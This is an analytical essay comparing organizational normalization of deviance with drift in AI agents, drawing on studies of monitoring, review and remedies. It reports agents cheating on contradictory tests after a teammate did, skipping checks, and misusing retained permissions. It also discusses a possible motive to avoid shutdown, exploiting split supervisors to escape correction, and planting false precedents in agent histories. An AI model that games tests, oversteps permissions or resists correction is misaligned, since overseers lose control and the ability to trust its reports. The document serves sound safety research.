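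| Mechanism | What it requires | Does an AI agent have it? | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success read as safety | A good outcome after a departure, on record at the next decision | Yes, in its context or notes | Shown for rewarded habits, plausible for safety rules |
| Moving reference point | Comparison with the last accepted case | Yes, if its context contains earlier approvals | Plausible |
| Written precedent | Records that outlast whoever made the decision | Yes | Shown |
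| Imitation | Knowledge of what others did | Yes, when agents share messages or results | Shown in some models |
| Production pressure | A target that competes with a limit, and someone pushing for it | Only as text, or as reward in training | Shown for messages; real deadlines and budgets exist only in the surrounding organization |
| Structural secrecy | Overseers who see less than those doing the work | Yes, through summaries and sub-agents | Loss of information shown, worse oversight plausible |
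| Means becoming ends | A temporary goal that outlives its reason | Yes | Shown in some models |
| Gaps in the mandate | Instructions that leave room for choice | Yes | Shown |
| Interest in budgets, careers and survival | Something to gain or lose beyond the task | No budget or career; survival is unsettled | Budgets and careers exist only in the surrounding organization |
| Socialization of newcomers | Newcomers who learn a group's norms and keep them | It learns them, but keeps them only through records or training | Learning shown; lasting change absent once the context is gone |

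### Past success and the last accepted case

Past success can make an agent less careful only through the agent's record of it. Agents that read short histories of well-rated behaviour repeated that behaviour where it caused harm, and Qwen3-4B wrote code for fewer hard problems after solving easy ones without code. But a safety check may matter only once in a thousand runs, and people misjudge such checks because outcomes so rarely prove them wrong. Nobody seems to have compared an agent whose record contains 24 checks skipped without harm to a matched agent whose record contains 24 completed checks.

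Agents check less as a task goes on. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, they explored and verified less late in a task than early on, and took on average 4.3 fewer steps per request. This resembles complacency, but agents may also need fewer steps for later requests because they have already loaded and cleaned the data.

The moving reference point has the least experimental support on either side. The jar experiments on people did not hold up, and no experiment has given an agent a numerical limit along with approvals that exceed it. There is some reason to expect agents to drift less far than the earlier calculation suggests, in which every approval allowed 10% more than the last. An agent rereads its instructions at each step, so the original limit L keeps some influence. Suppose it compares each case with a point halfway between L and the last accepted level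 *a*, and approves anything up to 10% above that point. The accepted level then settles where

a = 1.1 × (0.5L + 0.5a),

which gives about 1.22 times L. If L has a weight of only 20%, the level settles at about 1.83 times L. If a summary drops L altogether, nothing stops the growth.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departure from their goal levelled off in this way during long conversations instead of growing without limit. That fits the calculation, but many other processes also level off, and the conversations involved no approvals.

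### Records, colleagues and newcomers

Written precedent carries over best because it depends little on anyone's state of mind. NASA kept accepting foam strikes after its managers changed, and several models that kept to their goal in their own runs drifted from it when they continued from GPT-4o mini's record.

Models differ in how much a record of earlier mistakes misleads them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how well models solved the same problems with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, performance in one condition barely predicted performance in the other (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean that the problems kept the same order of difficulty). GPT-4.1 could therefore fail even a problem it normally solved if the conversation already contained wrong answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73.

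Agents may depend on records more than people do. An engineer might remember that a waiver caused a bitter argument even if the file doesn't mention it, but an agent has only the file.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* tested imitation with 420 teams of three agents, whose coding tasks each included a test that contradicted the instructions. A scripted teammate said it had cheated to pass the test, said it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or said nothing. Agents cheated 66.2% of the time when the teammate said it had cheated, 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem, and 62.9% when it said nothing.

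Individual models differed widely from those averages. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% after the cheater's message and 45% after the honest one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, although more than 90% of the Claude agents read the cheater's message. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message. Imitation can therefore spread honesty as well as cheating, but it has little effect on a model that would behave the same way whatever its teammate did.

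Some of the cheating agents called their shortcut "the team norm", although they had only just joined the team. An agent can apparently pick up an organization's habit from a single message, whereas a person might need months. The agent loses the habit when its context disappears, unless someone saves the record or trains the model on it. *Governance by Design* (2026), which applies the sociologist Talcott Parsons's ideas to societies of agents, treats training before release as their socialization. That is reasonable for dispositions that every copy of a model shares, but an agent will usually pick up one company's habits only from text.

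### Pressure, summaries and oversight

Production pressure can reach an AI agent only as text or, during training, as reward, because the agent has no living expenses or deadlines of its own. Messages from unhappy stakeholders led some of the simulated fund managers to drift from their goal. But *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* reports that in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, telling agents that they had repeatedly failed was the only pressure that increased cheating.

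The company behind the agent faces production pressure in the full sense. Barkett and colleagues warn against staged releases in which moving to the next stage is the default and stopping requires evidence of failure. Such releases would reverse the burden of proof, as happened at the Challenger teleconference. An agent that never drifts would not prevent the company from making this mistake.

Structural secrecy requires only a division of labour, which agents have when they delegate to sub-agents. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) describes agents that lose context when they hand work over and treat compressed summaries as authoritative. The loss of information is well established, since automatic summaries have dropped companies' own rules. It is less clear how often an overseeing agent then approves something it would otherwise have stopped.

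NASA headquarters could not easily recover what a briefing had left out. Omissions by AI agents are easier to recover because software can store every message and command. But someone has to store and review these records, and few of the surveyed developers did.

### Ends, gaps and interests

Merton's officials had pride in their craft and pensions to protect, but an agent can treat a means as an end without either. After the temporary phase ended, GPT-4o mini often named its temporary goal as its real one. Most newer models named the right goal but kept some of the old holdings, so the mechanism seems weaker in them but is still present.

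Agents also fill gaps in their instructions. The agent at the simulated asset management firm usually emailed ineligible people when its instructions left out the legal limits. Menon and colleagues suggest that drift under vague instructions could reflect real uncertainty about the goal, or a reading of it that suits the model's existing preferences. Reversing the goal can help to distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that is only uncertain should err about equally in both directions, while one with a preference should err mostly in one. The earlier fund managers drifted further from the goal of profit than from the goal of cutting emissions, and GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were more likely to break instructions that weakened security than ones that protected it. Preference therefore probably plays a part, though the opposing messages may not have been equally persuasive.

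The agency in the pollution example was more calculating. It moved policy just far enough that the two lawmakers could not agree to move it back. To do the same, an AI agent would need to predict a disagreement between its supervisors and exploit it. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent would do this by giving it two supervisors who must agree before they can correct it.

The analogy is weakest on institutional interests, since an agent does not get a promotion for running a larger department. Han and colleagues call some of their agents' strategies "self-interested", but the interest was a score that the instructions told the agents to maximize. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that contracts and the balance of risk and reward shape incentives in a firm, whereas a reward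 function sets them in a system of agents.

A survival motive is harder to rule out. An agent can't finish its task if it is shut down, so strong pursuit of the task could give it a reason to avoid shutdown. The drift experiments don't test this. Mission creep may not require ambition, since many NATO officials opposed their own organization's expansion. An agent that defines its job broadly could expand it as experts do, by taking one reasonable step after another.

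### Copies, restarts and replays

Some features of AI agents have no human counterpart, and each can make drift either easier or harder to control.

A restarted agent has the same weights it had before it first deviated, whereas NASA could not return its engineers to their 1977 expectation that no gas would touch the O-rings. A restart removes everything the agent learned during the run, including anything useful. It also restores the faults the model started with, so restarting GPT-5.6 Sol would not stop it from cheating.

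Copies of a model share its faults. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of defects. If three such reviewers fail independently, only 0.8% of defects (0.2³) will get past all three. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of the defects it misses are ones it can never detect, at least 10% of all defects will get past them, however many copies are added.

*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) provides data on repeated review. Farrag removed 141 agreed decisions from 47 software designs and had the same model review each design three times. A single review caught about 62% of the omissions. If the misses had been independent, all three reviews would have missed seven or eight of the 141, but they missed 43. A review system built on a different model caught only 7 of those 43, so most of them probably left too few clues in the design for any reader to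 notice. Copies of a model can fail together because they read the same incomplete document as well as because they have the same weights.

Sameness also makes faults easier to correct. Developers who find a fault in one copy know where to look in the others and can replace every copy at once, whereas an organization has to retrain its staff person by person. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists correlated failures and short-lived identities among the features of agents that may require new approaches to permissions. Short-lived identities make trust harder to establish because an agent that exists for an hour has little time to build a record of its own.

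Researchers can also rerun an agent's past. *ContextEcho* (2026) uses 57 long coding sessions that real users agreed to share, and branches them at several points, including before and after the software compressed the history. Because the model stays fixed, researchers can test how the accumulated session affects its behaviour. They found that even leading models moved away from their usual manner. Researchers can't do this with a human organization, for example by rerunning 1985 at Thiokol without flight 51-B. But because an agent's history can be edited, an attacker can insert a false precedent, or a careless summary can remove the reason for an exception, and the agent will have no memory that contradicts the new version.

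Agents also repeat their work quickly, which helps with testing. The shuttle took almost five years to complete 24 safe flights. About 3,000 consecutive runs without a failure would bring the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate down to 1 in 1,000, and a company running enough copies could finish them in a day. The runs would have to resemble real use, whereas the earlier shuttle flights had launched in warmer weather than Challenger did on its last flight. Speed is a disadvantage once agents are deployed. If a company runs 100,000 tasks a day and one in 1,000 ends with a saved note recommending a shortcut, its agents will have 100 new precedents before anyone has read any of the notes.

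### Remedies as a test

If two kinds of drift share a mechanism, a remedy that interrupts it should work on both. A remedy that works on both is imperfect evidence of a shared mechanism, because aspirin relieves headaches with different causes. The evidence is more informative when the remedy interrupts only one mechanism.

| Remedy for people | Version for AI agents | What it should interrupt |
|---|---|---|
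| Independent review | A reviewing model that starts fresh | Commitment to one's own earlier decisions |
| Return to the original standard | Restated goals | Comparison with the last accepted case |
| Staff rotation | Cleared context | Memory of past successes |
| Waivers with expiry dates | Expiring permissions | Exceptions that become permanent |

Fresh review improves agents' work. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, gave seven coding models a critic that started with a new context, ran its own checks and returned its findings. Average accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 3.9 to 6.6 on another, and costs rose by at most 25%. Reminders to check recent changes helped less, with average effects between −0.3 and +5.4 points. But the critic was a separate model that did extra work, so the gain doesn't show that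 the coding models were biased toward their earlier choices. The study also didn't measure drift.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) comes closer to testing attachment. A model looked for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of work, either in the session that had produced the work or in a new one. Song scored it with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. Review in a new session scored 28.6%, well above the 21.7% for a second review in the original session but not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review there. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the data, and notes that the sessions also differ in whether the reviewer can see the original request. If a model defended its own decisions as Thiokol's managers did, a new session should probably have made a bigger difference.

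The reviewer's access to the original standard matters more. In one of Farrag's designs, the developer had asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document specified five minutes. Reviewers who saw only the document caught 1 of 423 such conflicts, while reviewers who also read the original conversation caught 416. The first figure is low partly because Farrag kept only conflicts that test readers had failed to spot from the document alone. Reviewers who read the conversation also caught more of the omitted decisions, 94.8% compared with 62.4%.

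The model found errors visible in the document almost equally well whether or not it had read the conversation. This suggests that a reviewer can read the conversation and stay independent. But Farrag's conversations contained sound agreements and no history of loosened standards. When an agent has drifted, its reviewer probably needs the original agreement without the later exceptions. NASA's tracking system instead compared new damage with damage on earlier flights.

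Restating the goal helps, within limits. In *Drift No More?*, reminders lowered the level at which drift settled. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested five ways of reminding a model of its assigned character, all of which slowed its departure from that character without stopping it. Reminders that addressed the specific change in behaviour worked best. Using monitoring only to time a fixed reminder worked no better than repeating it on a schedule. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) similarly found that, on long tasks, well-chosen reminders worked better than giving an agent passive access to its memory.

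These results mostly show that a reminder helps a model that has lost track of something. NASA's engineers, by contrast, knew the original standard and believed they had good reasons to accept some damage. To test for the same mechanism in an agent, researchers would have to restate the limit beside an approval that gives reasons for exceeding it.

The effect of clearing an agent's context is better evidence of a shared mechanism. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, trimming the record kept a model accurate for longer, whereas new models that inherited a drifted record often drifted too. So replacing the agent works if the record is also removed, but can fail if the record stays, much as replacing managers failed to change how NASA treated foam. The match isn't conclusive, because a model that merely continues patterns would behave the same way as one that defers to precedent.

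Saved notes can undermine both of these remedies. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent accumulated 50 memories while its description of itself was altered. Restoring the original description did not simply undo the change in its behaviour. One of the paper's two possible explanations is that the memories preserved the change.

Expiring permissions work in a narrower sense. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *CreepScope* that an agent could misuse permissions it no longer needed if it kept them, but not if they expired after each step. This is true almost by definition. Expiry limits the damage from drift, but this result doesn't show that the agent drifts less. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a task may end while its permission is still valid, and that too many renewal requests lead tired users to grant broad,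 lasting approval. An expiry date forces a new decision, but the person making it can still treat the last approval as a precedent, as Mulloy's repeated waivers of the O-ring launch constraint suggest.

### Borrowing from organization theory

Xian and colleagues want engineers to adapt the principles of organization science to agents in "machine-compatible" form. They consider a principle H constructive if it improves average performance over a baseline principle H₀:

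E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)],

where R measures the performance of a system S across a set of tasks. For example, a medical system might divide work among specialist agents, as a hospital divides it among departments. If that led to better diagnoses than the baseline, the principle would pass. This is a sensible test for an engineer. It can't show that the arrangement helps agents for the same reason that it helps doctors, which is what a claim about shared mechanisms needs.

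Zhu (2026) argues in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* that a mechanism should be transferred only after identifying the problem it solves for people and confirming that agents have that problem too. A hierarchy, for instance, gives people status and combines more information than one person could absorb. Agents don't need status, but their contexts are finite, so they may still need something to combine reports. Zhu's criterion is close to Hesse's requirement that an analogy rest on a causal connection. Zhu has built a prototype agent organization on this principle, with expiring permissions and permanent records, but has tested it only on a small scale.

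Liu calls groups of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue". They divide work, coordinate, follow routines and produce joint results, so theories about how human organizations do these things are relevant. But Liu says we can't assume that agents have motivation, identity, trust or moral accountability, because prompts, memory, tools and permissions sustain what they do.

In Liu's simulation of 8,000 tasks, committees, hierarchies and pipelines all did worse than a single agent. The simulation penalizes handing information between agents, so its assumptions partly determine that result. Liu also tested real models. Among the commercial ones, agents with a shared memory scored 94.1 for quality and a single agent scored 92.0, but coordination overhead cut Liu's measure of efficiency from 81 to 45. Liu ran each arrangement only 12 times. The runs support the view that copying a human structure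 can be wasteful, but they don't test whether agents have motives or identities. Liu's position on that question rests on a reasonable argument.

The two positions are compatible, since Xian and colleagues also warn against ascribing human-like agency to language models. The sharper disagreement is about socialization, which Liu says agents lack and *Governance by Design* treats as the main source of good behaviour. Part of this disagreement is about what the word means, because training does give a model lasting dispositions, but the model doesn't acquire them by joining a team. *Governance by Design* also holds that the human principal must bear the consequences of what an agent does, so it agrees with Liu about who is accountable.

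McCubbins and colleagues expected an agency to ignore complaints if nobody could punish it. An AI agent may have no career to threaten, but its owner can change its instructions or replace it without its agreement. The difficulty is then getting the owner to notice the drift and want to correct it.

Agents that work inside a human organization also need to use the safeguards it already has. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that for agents, the issue is often recognizing and properly using existing rules and escalation procedures, not designing new ones. A coding agent that doesn't recognize a company's procedure for exceptions can't request an exception when the test server is down. It may instead skip the tests without the review a manager could have provided.

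### Human words for software

"Acceptance", "norm" and "complacency" describe what people do, so using these words for software could seem to attribute to it a psychology that it doesn't have. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, avoids this problem by defining such words in terms of behaviour. In the report, an agent "plans" if it produces output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. The report doesn't claim that the underlying process resembles human thought.

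The four-part test already uses behaviour to judge noticing and accepting, and researchers can study the mechanisms of drift the same way. For instance, "success read as safety" can be restated as the claim that an agent is more likely to skip a step when its record shows an earlier skip that did no harm. Researchers can test this without deciding whether the agent feels confident. The human theory is also less psychological than the objection assumes. Barkett and colleagues emphasize that normalization of deviance originates in an organization's structure and culture, not in individuals who calculate that breaking a rule will benefit them.

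The objection is stronger when a prediction depends on what people feel. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, the researchers told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed their chat. They expected this to reduce forbidden messages about the agents' own tasks, because people tend to offend less when someone is watching. Instead, the share of agents that posted such messages rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the messages pointed out the faulty test, and some were addressed to "the team lead", so the agents may have treated the auditor as someone to inform. The prediction relied on offenders' fear of being caught, and it was wrong for these agents even though they could still learn from a colleague's example.
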